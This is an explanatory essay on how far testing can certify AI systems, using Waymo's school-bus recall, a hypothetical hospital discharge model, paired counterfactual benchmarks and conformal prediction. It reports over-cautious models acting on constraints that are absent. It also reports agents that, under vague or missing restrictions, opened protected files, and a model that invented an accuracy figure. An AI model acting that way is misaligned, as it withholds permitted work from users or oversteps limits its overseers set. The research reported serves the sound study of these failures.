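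In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said the fix was complete (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026).

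Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, with 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury than average human drivers would have had over the same distance on comparable streets. This is a strong claim about crash rates, backed by far more evidence than most AI systems have. It is consistent with the trouble over buses, because driving past a bus without hitting anyone doesn't count as a crash.

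A rate per mile can also make the problem look tiny. Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin by June 2026, so its 24 violations there come to about one every 900,000 miles. But a car meets a stopped school bus on very few of those miles. A parent would want to know how often the car drives past a stopped bus when it meets one, and neither the recall report nor Waymo's published mileage gives the number of encounters needed to calculate that.

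The case is weaker evidence for a heavy tail, because a stopped school bus is a common sight that any competent person would list among the things a driver must respond to. Waymo deployed the new software broadly in mid-September, and its engineers identified the behaviour fairly quickly, in October. Two more recalls in 2026 fit Koopman's picture of trouble emerging late, though they also involved familiar hazards. One followed NHTSA's finding that cars might drive into standing water, and the other its finding that they might enter closed construction zones on freeways. The school bus case illustrates the simpler point that the cars on the road in late September were no longer running the software that had driven the first 100 million miles.

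### When the cases or the system change

The zero-failure bound applies only to the system that was tested, on cases drawn in the same way. If someone had assumed that Waymo's first 100 million miles included no instances of this behaviour, they would have concluded with 95% confidence that it happened less than once in 33 million miles. Between 25 September and 14 November, when Waymo was driving about two million miles a week, it received 12 citations, or roughly one for every 1.2 million miles. The calculation would have been sound for the old software, but the citation rate with the new software was nearly 30 times the bound.

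Even the first part is doubtful, because NHTSA thought similar incidents had likely happened earlier. Education Week (2026) reports that Atlanta's schools counted nine violations from May 2025 onwards, so some may predate the August release.

The system can also stay the same while its cases change, which statisticians call *distribution shift*. The hospital might close its rehabilitation unit, or start taking patients from a district with more tower blocks. If the hospital knows that no kind of case will become more than five times as common as it was during the test, the miss rate can be at most 0.5%, five times the old limit of 0.1%. This calculation doesn't work for kinds of case that didn't exist during the test. For example, a test from 2018 puts no limit on how often a model would overlook a household's risk from Covid-19 in 2020.

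Koopman expects this to get harder as robotaxi companies expand, since new cities bring new local habits and events. Kalai and colleagues likewise list distribution shift among the causes of language models' errors. They suggest that a question such as whether a pound of feathers is heavier than a pound of lead may cause errors in some models because it is unlike most of their training data.

Cases can also fail to be independent, which is easy to overlook because the sample still looks large. For example, a strike by home carers might happen in one week out of 200 and change the decision for half the patients discharged that week. A model that ignored strikes would have a long-run miss rate of 0.25%, two and a half times the certified limit. But the hospital collected its 3,000 patients in 14 consecutive weeks, and at least 93% of such periods contain no strike. For this factor, the test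 amounts to 14 weeks of observation, regardless of the number of patients. A random sample of 3,000 patients from many years of records would be expected to include seven or eight cases in which the strike mattered, and would almost certainly have revealed the fault.

Koopman raises a related worry about robotaxis, which call a human for help when they are unsure. A power cut could confuse many cars at once, and a company that had staffed for the average number of calls would not have enough people to answer them.

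### When the grader misses it too

The bound also assumes that the grader notices every miss. If the nurses on the panel catch only half of the model's misses, whatever the cause, a clean run of n cases limits the true rate to about 6/n instead of 3/n. A larger sample can make up for the misses they overlook.

Random sampling can't reveal misses that the grading panel overlooks along with the model. If neither considers the lift, the hospital will record every patient sent home to a broken lift as a success. Checking three million patients instead of 3,000 would make no difference, because the chance of catching this miss is zero each time. The resulting figure would be a limit on the rate of misses that the panel can recognise, but the hospital could easily mistake it for a limit on all misses.

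Shared blind spots are a particular danger when one AI system grades another, because models that learned from similar text may well overlook the same things. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used benchmarks for language models and found that four relied on a language model for grading, which may sometimes mark a confident wrong answer as correct. Nine of the ten gave no credit for answering "I don't know". A hospital that accepted only "discharge" or "keep in" would similarly give no credit to a model that asked whether the lift was working, even though asking may be the best response to an incomplete record.

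A grader who looks only at decisions will pass a model that is right by luck, such as one that keeps every patient over 75 in hospital. Random sampling can put an upper bound on how often the model's decisions are wrong, but only a test that deliberately changes a particular fact can show whether that fact affected a decision.

In one Waymo incident, a human checker failed in the same way as others on the scene. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus whose red lights were flashing and whose stop arms were out. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed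 the bus while it was stopped.

This failure differed from the one that led Waymo to recall its vehicles, because the car had identified the right fact and asked the right question. That makes the count of incidents after the fix harder to interpret, since some of them may have had nothing to do with the original fault. Koopman notes that remote assistants have to step in when the car has trouble with a situation, often without having seen what led up to it. Cases that are hard for the system are therefore likely to be hard for the person checking it, and the two will fail together more often than if their errors were independent.

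Austin learned about the violations because the buses carried their own cameras, which recorded the stop arm from the other side regardless of what the car or the assistant had noticed. The discharge panel has no independent source like this, because it reads the same record as the model. The hospital will find out about a broken lift missing from that record only if someone calls the man after he has gone home.

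## Sensitivity to a factor: testing whether a decision changes when it should

A hospital can test whether the discharge model takes account of broken lifts by taking the record of the man on the fourth floor, making a copy in which the lift works, and giving the model both. If the model recommends discharging him in only one version, the lift made the difference, because nothing else in the record changed. The hospital can do this for any factor it can name, however rare, without waiting for a case to turn up in a random sample.

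### Scoring a pair

A model's answers can vary from one run to the next, so testers use many pairs and often run each several times. Let pA be the share of factor-present cases in which the system takes the action that the factor calls for, such as keeping the patient in. Let pR be the share of factor-absent cases in which it takes the same action. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li and colleagues define *selectivity* as

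S = pA − pR

If the model keeps 95% of patients in hospital when the lift is broken and 10% when it works, S is 0.85. S is 0 if the model keeps the same share in both versions, whether because it ignores the lift or because it keeps everyone in.

Many tests contain only factor-present cases and report pA alone. On such a test, the model that keeps everyone in scores 100%. Its accuracy over both halves of the pairs would be 50%, since it gets every factor-absent case wrong. In general, accuracy over both halves is (pA + 1 − pR)/2, and the one-sided score exceeds it by

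½ [pR − (1 − pA)]

Here pR is how often the system applies the factor when it is absent, and 1 − pA is how often it misses the factor when it is present. Testing only cases where the factor is present therefore overstates the accuracy of any system that makes the first error more often than the second.

### The car-wash question

In February 2026 someone asked four chat assistants whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, and all four recommended walking. Opper AI's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* found that 11 correctly chose driving on a single run, but only five did so on all ten runs. OpenAI's GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten.

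In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) looked for instructions that would fix the problem, running the question 20 times under each of six conditions on Claude Sonnet 4.5. With no added instructions, the model was never right. Details about the user's car and where it was parked raised accuracy to 30%, and an instruction to set out the situation, task, action and result before answering raised it to 85%. In the follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 100% with that instruction alone, but 0% and 30% when the instruction was placed inside two longer prompts of the kind a company might use in a product. If a hospital tested its model with a short prompt and then deployed it with a long one, the test results might no longer hold.

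*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) contains 100 questions with hidden catches. One is whether to walk or drive when returning a rental car to an agency across the street, and another is whether to walk or sail to the dock where a boat needs repairs. Eight models averaged only 40% on questions of this type, although the best of them scored 80.3% overall.

In all these tests, the catch applies to every question. Low scores are good evidence of failure, because a model that recommends walking has overlooked the car. High scores are more ambiguous, because a model that always picks the cautious option would also recommend driving. Li and colleagues therefore suggest also asking about a trip to the car wash to buy a gift card, where walking is fine.

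### Varying the distance

Li and colleagues studied the car-wash question most closely in seven models whose weights anyone can download, because they could read the exact probability of each answer. They asked about car washes at 14 distances, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and asked about trips to a coffee shop for comparison. It makes sense to walk to a nearby coffee shop and drive to a distant one. Distance shouldn't matter for the car wash because the car has to be there, so a model that decided on that basis would favour driving at every distance.

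None of the seven models behaved like that. Their preference for walking to the car wash fell with distance along a curve of nearly the same shape as their preference for walking to the coffee shop, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.97. The car wash lowered the whole curve by a roughly constant amount, so six of the models switched to driving at a shorter distance than they did for coffee, but only once the car wash was somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres away. Li and colleagues found the same pattern when the errand was to fill the tank or replace a flat tyre.

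The seventh model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving to the car wash at every distance and would have passed the original test. But its preference also shifted steadily with distance, and its tendency to answer "walk" was weak for any destination. For coffee 10 metres away, it was only about two and a half times as likely to answer "walk" as "drive", while Alibaba's Qwen3-32B was more than 4,000 times as likely. Even a small effect from the car wash was therefore enough to make "drive" GPT-OSS-120B's more likely answer.

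The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, which may make them look worse than they would in normal use. Answers obtained this way can be strange. A smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, favoured walking to the coffee shop even when it was 100 kilometres away. Hidden constraints affected the models' choices more in some other situations. When the tempting option was a cheaper business that couldn't do the job, five of six models chose correctly at every price.

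### One hundred pairs

To test more than a few errands, Li and colleagues first wrote 500 prompts and ran them on 14 models. The models answered correctly 84% of the time when a hidden constraint applied and 74% of the time when it was removed. But the two versions of a question differed in length by about ten words on average, so something other than the constraint might have changed the answers.

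Li and colleagues then built CORE-100, a set of 100 pairs whose two versions differ in length by at most two words. In one pair, a couch becomes a lamp, which is light enough to carry. Five people judged each version, and nobody saw both versions of the same scenario. The researchers kept a pair only if at least four of the five agreed on the best action in each version and the change reversed it. Ten models then each chose between two options, seven times for each version.

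| | Factor present (pA) | Factor absent (pR) | Selectivity (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
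| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |

Claude Opus 4.6 had a perfect score when the factor was present, so it would have come first on a test that included only those cases. It ranked fourth among the models by selectivity because in 19 of the 100 scenarios it usually chose the cautious action whether or not the factor was present. All ten models acted on absent constraints more often than they missed real ones. A discharge model with the same tendency would look careful on a test made up of patients with problems at home, but it would also keep patients in hospital who could have left.

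The models still often neglected constraints like the car wash, where something has to be physically present at the destination. They chose the right action in 73% of such cases, compared with at least 92% for every other type. The average model recommended driving only 46% of the time when asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car.

The human score is inflated because Li and colleagues used the same people's judgements to select the pairs and dropped scenarios on which people disagreed. The ranking is also out of date, since they tested models available in July 2026 and stronger ones have come out since. But the gap between one-sided and paired scores follows from how the scores are calculated, so it will affect any model that leans towards caution.

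### Fixes and graders

Paired scoring also changes which remedies seem to work. Li and colleagues tested three general instructions, such as to think step by step or to list the conditions that must hold for the goal to succeed, on four models. Only one of the 12 combinations clearly improved selectivity, by 0.04. Listing conditions had raised the share of the earlier 500 prompts that GPT-5.4 got right all ten times from 66% to 75%, but it lowered the model's selectivity on CORE-100 by 0.04.

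A fourth instruction was to imagine that the most obvious resource or place in the question was unavailable. DeepSeek R1 remained about as accurate as before when the factor was present, but its selectivity dropped from 0.84 to about 0.53 because it behaved as though the constraint always applied. A hospital could make the same mistake by telling its model to imagine that every patient's lift is broken, and it would not notice the problem if it tested the model only on patients whose lifts were broken.

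Grading instructions can also cause errors. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade 480 answers from CORE-100. It made no mistakes when its instructions gave the right answer for each version separately. When both versions shared a note describing the constraint, it marked as wrong 95 of 96 correct answers to versions without the constraint. A rubric that reads "the lift is broken, so the patient should stay" would similarly penalise a model for sending the patient home after the lift is repaired.

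### Requirements that users leave out

In a paired test, the question at least implies the factor. But people often ask for help without mentioning what matters, and several benchmarks test whether an AI agent (a model that can take actions with software tools) discovers it.

In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) put 16 models in charge of a simulated iPhone. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to connect a colleague's AirPods so that they can share a podcast, one earbud each. Stereo sound would give each listener only one channel, so the agent should switch the phone to mono. It should also centre the left-right balance, which is set far to the right. The user mentions neither problem, but the agent can find both in the phone's settings.

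The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of the 205 scenarios. That rate can't be used to estimate how often it would fail real users, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter used model failures to select the scenarios. They had a model revise each draft scenario until the model attempting it failed or the revisions reached a set limit, then kept only the scenarios that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed. If the models had handled 90% of ordinary requests without trouble, this procedure would have discarded most of those requests. The test does show that models sometimes miss requirements they could have discovered, for example because they act before looking around. But it doesn't measure selectivity, since an agent that switched to mono whenever anyone mentioned AirPods would satisfy the mono requirement.

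*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a paired design. It includes 48 tasks, such as scheduling meetings or repairing a network, each with one complete version and six in which the goal, background or restrictions are vague or missing. Five models attempted every version three times under each of four harnesses (the software that passes a model its instructions and tools), for a total of 20,160 runs.

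With complete instructions, the agents finished 77% of the tasks and complied with every restriction in 98.7% of runs. When the restrictions were vague or missing, completion fell by only 2 percentage points on average while compliance fell by 73, so someone who checked only completion would have noticed almost no change.

The fall in compliance does not necessarily show a failure to take in context, because an agent can take in a restriction only if it has some way of knowing about it. In one task, the agent has to find three times for a meeting. The complete version forbids it to open certain protected files, and the tools that open them are described as exposing private information and not being needed. The version with missing restrictions omits the ban and the warnings, and includes an instruction to use "any readiness or validation material that appears useful", which in practice invites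 the agent to open the protected files. A competent assistant given those instructions would probably open them too. By the definition of relevance used here, the agent did not miss a factor, because the unstated ban would not have changed what a competent person decided with the same information.

Huang and colleagues checked the rest of each task to make sure no other instruction or tool description would restore the restrictions they had removed. The 4.7% compliance rate when restrictions were missing therefore mostly measures how much agents depend on being told. The contrast with the 98.7% rate under complete instructions is even reassuring, since it suggests that agents respond strongly to restrictions they can read.

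Compliance was 46.6% when the restrictions were vague, which is harder to excuse. In the vague version of the meeting task, the agent must not retrieve anything clearly secret, but the tools' descriptions present the protected files as part of the final submission. A careful person might stop to ask. *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of phone assistants, has separate categories for details that an assistant can infer from the user's history and details it can get only by asking. Across the six incomplete versions in AM-Bench, the agents asked for clarification in only about 9 to 11% of runs under three of the harnesses and 27% under the fourth. Nobody answered their questions, so Huang and colleagues estimated the effect of answers by substituting results from the complete version. For vague or missing restrictions, compliance would have risen by only about 4.5 points, because the agents had mostly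 gone ahead without asking.

### Requirements an agent could have found

A fairer test would make every unstated requirement discoverable. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, built 64 software and research tasks this way. In their example, an online checkout keeps timing out, and the user asks for a feature that retries the payment. The logs show that a timed-out payment has usually gone through, so a simple retry would charge customers twice. An agent that read the logs would know to check before charging again.

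Each task has five requirements, and the user's first instruction never covers more than two of them. Human reviewers checked that an agent could work out the others from the project's files or by running experiments. The success rates of eight leading models were 53 to 67 percentage points lower with the partial instruction than with a full one. GPT-5.6-Sol, a newer model than any in CORE-100, had the smallest drop. Agents could resubmit up to three times after the simulated user described what went wrong, but this did not close the gap.

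An agent had to meet all five requirements to succeed, so one that found only four still failed. The reviewers' check also shows only that the evidence was there, not that a competent engineer would have found it in the same time. Even so, Liu and colleagues traced most failures to how agents used evidence. Some never opened the decisive record, and others fixed the one case the user had complained about but missed the general rule behind it. Unlike most of the violations in AM-Bench, these are failures to take in the context.

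The problem also occurs outside artificial tasks. In 100 real coding sessions, Liu and colleagues found that 56% of users' first instructions left out something the work turned out to need. An agent could have inferred 52% of the useful requirements that users added later, but it would have had to ask about the rest or wait to be told.

### Recognising a requirement and acting on it

*Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines tasks in which a long document contains rules that the user's question doesn't repeat. For example, a user asks for a log of anomalies, and the document specifies the exact warning to write when an event number is missing. The benchmark has 1,899 tasks and 31,592 grading items, more than half of which check whether the answer follows such rules. 77% of the rules could not be inferred from the user's question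 alone, but 95.5% of the rules could be traced to the document.

GPT-5.1 satisfied 76% of the grading items but satisfied all of them in only 23% of the tasks. Zhong and colleagues then had it list the document's requirements before answering. The lists covered 61% of the grading items well and another 33% partially, so the model could find most of the requirements when prompted. When it also had to write its answer from the list, check the answer against the list and fix any mistakes, the share of fully correct tasks rose to 28%. Its list covered 83% of the items it still failed. Some of these entries may have been too vague to help, but the model had often identified a requirement and then failed to meet it.

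A hospital that asked its model to list everything relevant to a discharge could therefore get an impressive answer and learn little about how the model makes decisions. The list might still help the hospital decide what to test.

Newer models seem to have narrowed this gap. *HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 messages written as if from people whose circumstances rule out the usual advice. In one, a doctoral student in the United States can't attend her father's burial because of a travel ban she doesn't mention. A model that recommends an emergency visa has failed to recognise her situation. People from the regions concerned correctly recognised the situation in 94.5% of the 200 messages they checked, so the messages contained enough clues for readers who knew the region.

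Another AI model graded the answers from 1 to 5. All 15 models scored lower for giving advice the person could follow than for understanding the person's situation, by 24% on average. For the newest model, GPT-6.1-Sol, the gap was only 5% (4.17 versus 4.41). But it scored 2.68 for avoiding advice that could bring punishment from the person's family, employer or community, slightly below the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. The local readers identified the situations but didn't write advice, so it isn't clear how large the gap would be for people.

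### The cost of covering a list

The number of pairs a tester needs depends on the factor's *influence*, the probability that changing it would change the system's decision in a randomly chosen case. If the influence is i, the chance that the decision stays the same in all m random pairs is (1 − i)^m, so a tester needs about 3/i pairs for a 95% chance of seeing it change at least once.

Testing with pairs can require far fewer cases than waiting for the factor to occur naturally. Suppose a broken lift decides one discharge in 10,000, but one patient in 100 would be stranded if their lift broke. The hospital would need about 30,000 ordinary cases to be reasonably sure of including one decided by a broken lift. If it instead takes a sample of patients and edits a copy of each record to say the lift is broken, about 300 pairs should be enough to show that a model uses this information, provided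 the model responds to it as the nurses would. The hospital could use even fewer pairs by choosing patients with walking frames who live upstairs, since it already knows that the lift matters to them.

The hospital can't certify a list claim just by showing that the model responds to each factor at least once. Suppose it wants 95% confidence that, for every one of the forty home circumstances on its list, the model mishandles fewer than 5% of pairs like those in the test. The model must then handle 59 randomly chosen pairs per circumstance without a mistake, or 2,360 pairs in total. Testing forty circumstances doesn't require more pairs for each one, because a single badly handled circumstance would make the claim false, and that circumstance would have less than a 5% chance of passing all 59 of its pairs.

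This is practical, but the paired cases change only one circumstance at a time, and combinations are harder to cover. Thirty yes-or-no factors form 435 pairs, and each pair has four possible settings, which makes 1,740 settings. Every test case sets all thirty factors at once, so it covers 435 of these settings, and eight carefully planned cases can cover all 1,740. But the broken lift matters to someone who has a walking frame and lives upstairs, which is a combination of three factors. There are 32,480 possible settings of three factors, and eight cases can't cover them all. All thirty factors together have 1,073,741,824 combinations, which would take 34 years to test at one per second.

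### Finding the factors a system uses

If the model's decisions depended on only a few of the facts in the record, the hospital might hope to find those few without testing every fact separately. Computer scientists have a method for this, called junta testing. A function with yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output is a *k-junta* if it depends on at most k of its inputs. Without being given the relevant inputs in advance, a junta tester must distinguish a k-junta from a function that differs from every k-junta in at least a share ε of cases, and must be right at least two-thirds of the time.

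Bshouty (2020), in *Almost Optimal Distribution-free Junta Testing*, gives a method that needs about k/ε queries, apart from a logarithmic factor. The number of queries doesn't depend on how many inputs there are, so a record with a million tick boxes would take no more queries than one with a hundred. The main search works like this:

1. Divide the inputs at random into 2k² groups. If k is 5, there are 50 groups, and the chance that no two of five relevant inputs share a group is at least 80%.
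2. Draw a random case and set every input to zero, except those in groups already known to matter. Check whether the decision changes.
3. If it does, reset some of the groups at a time and keep halving the search until one responsible group remains. With 50 groups, this takes at most six queries. Add the group to those known to matter and return to step 2.
4. If more than k groups turn out to matter, the function is not a k-junta. If a long run of cases produces no change, the remaining groups have little effect on typical decisions.

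Further steps check whether a single input in each group accounts for the group's effect.

On a tick-box form, this method could show the hospital that its model relied on a few boxes and almost ignored the rest. A nurse would still have to say whether those were the right boxes. The method also tolerates differences that affect a share of cases smaller than ε, so it could miss a box that decides one discharge in 10,000.

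A more basic limit is that testers must be able to set every input, so the list of inputs must be fixed before the search begins. They can learn that box 317 matters without having suspected it, but if the form has no box for lifts, the search can't show them that the model ignores the lift.

Free text has this problem too, even though a computer stores a note as binary digits, which are a complete list of inputs. A note of 1,000 characters has 8,000 digits, but setting most of them to zero turns the note into gibberish, and a model's response to gibberish is a poor guide to how it treats patients. There is also no digit that records whether the lift works. One nurse might write that the lift is out of order, and another that the engineer is coming on Thursday. To test whether the model responds to the broken lift, somebody has to recognise that these notes describe the same circumstance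 and write versions in which the lift works.

Paired tests can therefore support a list claim, but the list includes only factors the tester has thought of. For example, the hospital will run 59 pairs on broken lifts only if someone there has thought that a broken lift might matter to the decision.

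## Weaker guarantees that remain

The hospital can still certify narrower claims about its discharge model, even though it cannot certify that the model takes every factor into account. It can also organise the ward so that a missed factor does less harm.

### A rate within a declared domain

A failure rate means little until the hospital states which cases it covers. Developers of self-driving cars do this by declaring an *operational design domain*, the conditions in which they intend the car to work. The hospital might limit its domain to adult surgical patients on three named wards who have records in the current format and are going home to addresses in the district. If the model handled 3,000 randomly chosen patients from this domain without a miss, the zero-failure bound would let the hospital certify a miss rate below 0.1% for such patients.

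Besides similar patients, alert graders and an unchanged model, the certificate needs something that keeps the model inside its domain. Koopman and Widen (2024) point out in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that a person used to do this. An aircraft's safety argument could cover only the weather its designers had in mind because the pilot was supposed to avoid anything worse. A driverless car has to detect for itself that it has left its domain, for example when heavy rain falls on a day forecast to be sunny.

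Software can easily reject a patient from the wrong ward because the record has a field for the ward, but it has no field showing that a patient's circumstances are unlike any in the test. Koopman and Widen describe the same difficulty in self-driving cars, which may not recognise a construction worker in yellow if their training data contained too few people wearing yellow.

The man on the fourth floor is an adult surgical patient on a covered ward, so he is inside the declared domain even though the model is wrong about him. The hospital could exclude everyone who lives upstairs and leave those patients to the nurses. That would remove the problem of lifts but make the model less useful, and the hospital can only exclude circumstances it has thought of.

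### A list with stated coverage

For a list claim, the hospital should also state which combinations of factors it tested. Koopman, Kane and Black use "corner case" for a combination of conditions that are each ordinary, such as an icy road with a low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian (*Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, 2019). They suggest testing essentially all such combinations to find the ones that cause trouble.

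This is feasible if the combinations are small. With thirty yes-or-no circumstances, each test record covers 4,060 of the 32,480 possible settings of three circumstances, and fewer than 80 well-chosen records can cover them all. Eighty records chosen at random would cover about 99% of the 438,480 possible settings of four.

These percentages measure only how many combinations appeared in the test. When a record mentions both a broken lift and a high fever, the model would rightly keep the patient in hospital even if it ignored the lift. The hospital therefore still needs paired records of patients who have no other reason to stay.

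With such pairs, the hospital could certify that the model responds properly to each listed circumstance in the stated combinations, provided that real records resemble the test records. The certification would not cover unlisted factors. Koopman and colleagues note that some conditions that are unremarkable to people, such as a light haze, can make a machine fail, so a list of what people find difficult will miss them. The hospital also needs new test records if it retrains the model after each failure. Koopman and colleagues write that a system debugged until it passes is free of the bugs "that the test suite knows how to find", but it may still have others.

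### A comparison with named people

The hospital may mainly want to know whether the model would do worse than the people who decide now. It could compare the model's decisions with those of the five nurses who handle discharges on these wards, using the same 3,000 patients. Patients whom both get right or both get wrong do not show which is better. Suppose that leaves 60 patients, and that only the nurses missed something in 40 cases and only the model in 20. If the two were equally good, each of the 60 misses would be equally likely to come from either, and the model would have 20 or fewer of them less than 1% of the time. The hospital could certify that the model misses relevant factors less often than these nurses do, for patients like these.

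This claim allows for human error, but it needs a standard of correctness that comes from neither the nurses nor the model. If the nurses' own decisions count as correct, the model can never do better than they do. The hospital could send someone to look at each patient's home, which would reveal broken lifts that neither the nurses nor the model knew about. The nurses must also work as they normally do. If they only read records, the comparison excludes whatever they notice at the bedside, and the expertise test showed that emergency doctors knew something beyond the score they were compared with.

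A favourable total doesn't show who suffers from the remaining mistakes. Koopman and Widen imagine a technology that halves road deaths but doubles deaths among pedestrians, which many people would find unacceptable. Similarly, the model's 20 misses might all be people stranded upstairs. Koopman and Widen add that the American vehicle regulator has traditionally looked for a pattern of harm that it can link to a specific behaviour or defect, rather than judging cars by their net effect on safety. This helps explain why Waymo's low crash rate did not prevent the school-bus recall.

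### Conformal prediction

A good average does not help the patient whose case the model gets wrong, so the hospital might have the model pass doubtful cases to a nurse. *Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that can decide which cases are doubtful. It works with any model, however inaccurate. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, set out the procedure and its limits. A small version for the discharge model would work like this:

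1. Take nine patients whom the developers did not use in training, and record what the nurses decided for each. These are the calibration patients.
2. Give each patient a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the nurses' decision. If the model gave "discharge" 95% and the nurses discharged the patient, the score is 0.05. If they kept the patient in, it is 0.95.
3. Sort the scores. Suppose they are 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.60 and 0.90.
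4. Choose an acceptable error rate α, here 20%. With n calibration patients, find the score at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. Here 0.8 × 10 is 8, and the eighth score is 0.60.
5. For a new patient, list every decision that would score 0.60 or less, which means every decision to which the model gives a probability of at least 40%.

If the model gives a new patient 95% for "discharge" and 5% for "keep in", the list contains only "discharge", and the hospital follows it. If the model gives 55% and 45%, both decisions are on the list and a nurse decides.

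The list will contain the nurses' decision at least 80% of the time. If the new patient comes from the same population as the nine calibration patients, the new patient's score is equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten scores are ranked. The list contains the nurses' decision whenever that score is among the lowest eight, which has probability 8/10. This argument doesn't depend on how the model works, but it fails if new patients come from a different population.

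The 80% is an average over, among other things, the possible choices of calibration patients. With only nine patients, the true figure for a particular choice could easily be 65% or 90%. With 999, it would usually be within about 2.5 percentage points of 80%.

The guarantee also averages over new patients. Suppose 800 of every 1,000 patients have simple home lives, and the list contains the right decision for 90% of them but for only 40% of the other 200. The overall figure is still 80%.

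The average can be especially misleading for cases that no nurse reviews. When both decisions are on the list, one of them must be right. If this happens for half the patients, all the errors fall on the other half, whose cases are not reviewed. The hospital could then be wrong about 40% of those unreviewed patients without breaking the 80% guarantee. If the model gives the man on the fourth floor a 97% probability of discharge, he will be in the unreviewed half.

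The hospital can calibrate separately for groups it can identify, such as patients who live alone. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the guarantee then holds within each group. If a group has no calibration patients, the method lists every possible decision, so all of that group's cases go to a nurse. This is a sensible way to treat an unfamiliar kind of patient, but it works only if the hospital has already defined the group.

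When features vary continuously, no method can usefully extend the guarantee to every individual case without making assumptions about the data. Suppose a procedure guaranteed 80% for each possible record, whatever the patients were like. For any given record, imagine a second world in which that record turns up once in a billion patients and the nurses always keep that patient in. Calibration samples from the two worlds would look the same. The procedure would have to list "keep in" for that record at least 80% of the time in the second world, and therefore in the real one. The same reasoning applies to "discharge" and to every other record. Angelopoulos and colleagues conclude that such a procedure can do no better than ignoring the patient and listing every possible decision 80% of the time.

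### Do models defer when they should?

Another way to decide when to defer is to compare costs. Suppose p is the probability that the model is right, a wrong decision costs W, and a nurse's review costs L. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)W, so the model should hand the case over when

p < 1 − L/W

If a wrong discharge is 50 times as bad as a review, the model should act alone only when it is at least 98% likely to be right.

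In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) tested eight mostly small language models on recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan. They told the models how accurate a simple predictor was on similar cases, then let them act or hand the case to a person. The accuracy at which a model handed over half its cases ranged from about 53% for GPT-5-mini to 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. Without the accuracy figure, the models' behaviour implied overconfidence in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, but it underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 percentage points on some loan decisions and overestimated it by up to 27 on some judgements about toxic comments.

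Training corrected much of this. After DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained one small model on worked examples of the cost calculation, it made almost no mistakes, even on a type of decision that was not in those examples. When they removed the accuracy figure, the model made one up and was right only about 84% of the time. A developer can therefore train a model to apply the rule, but the model still needs a figure for its reliability on the case in front of it, and nobody has that figure for a patient with an unprecedented problem at home.

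Confident mistakes are therefore the main weakness of deferral. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) reports that as confident errors became more common, the system asked for help less often, even though it needed more help. The paper also reports a test in which a smaller model could pass coding tasks to a larger one. The larger model solved only 54 of the 97 tasks that the smaller one had failed, so perfect deferral would still have left 43 failures.

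Koopman lists what has to go right when a robotaxi calls a remote assistant. The car must call whenever it needs help. The assistant must understand the situation, have the time and the controls to deal with it, and rarely be wrong, since the car can't correct the assistant's mistakes. A nurse who takes over a case from the discharge model also needs more information than the record that led to the model's error, and enough time to ring the family. If these conditions hold, the hospital can claim that a nurse decides the cases the model marks as uncertain, but this claim doesn't cover cases the model gets wrong without marking them.

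### Asking for what is missing

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, by Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), tests whether agents ask for facts they have not been given. They took 300 programming and database tasks and removed, made vague or contradicted three to five necessary facts in each. One task asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent can question a simulated colleague, who answers only questions about a real gap. Many of the gaps become apparent only after the agent starts work. In the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% from the task description alone.

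Trinh and colleagues also penalise needless questions. Their score combines the share of gaps the agent asks about with the share of its questions that concern a gap. An agent that asks 50 questions to find four out of five gaps scores only 14.5%.

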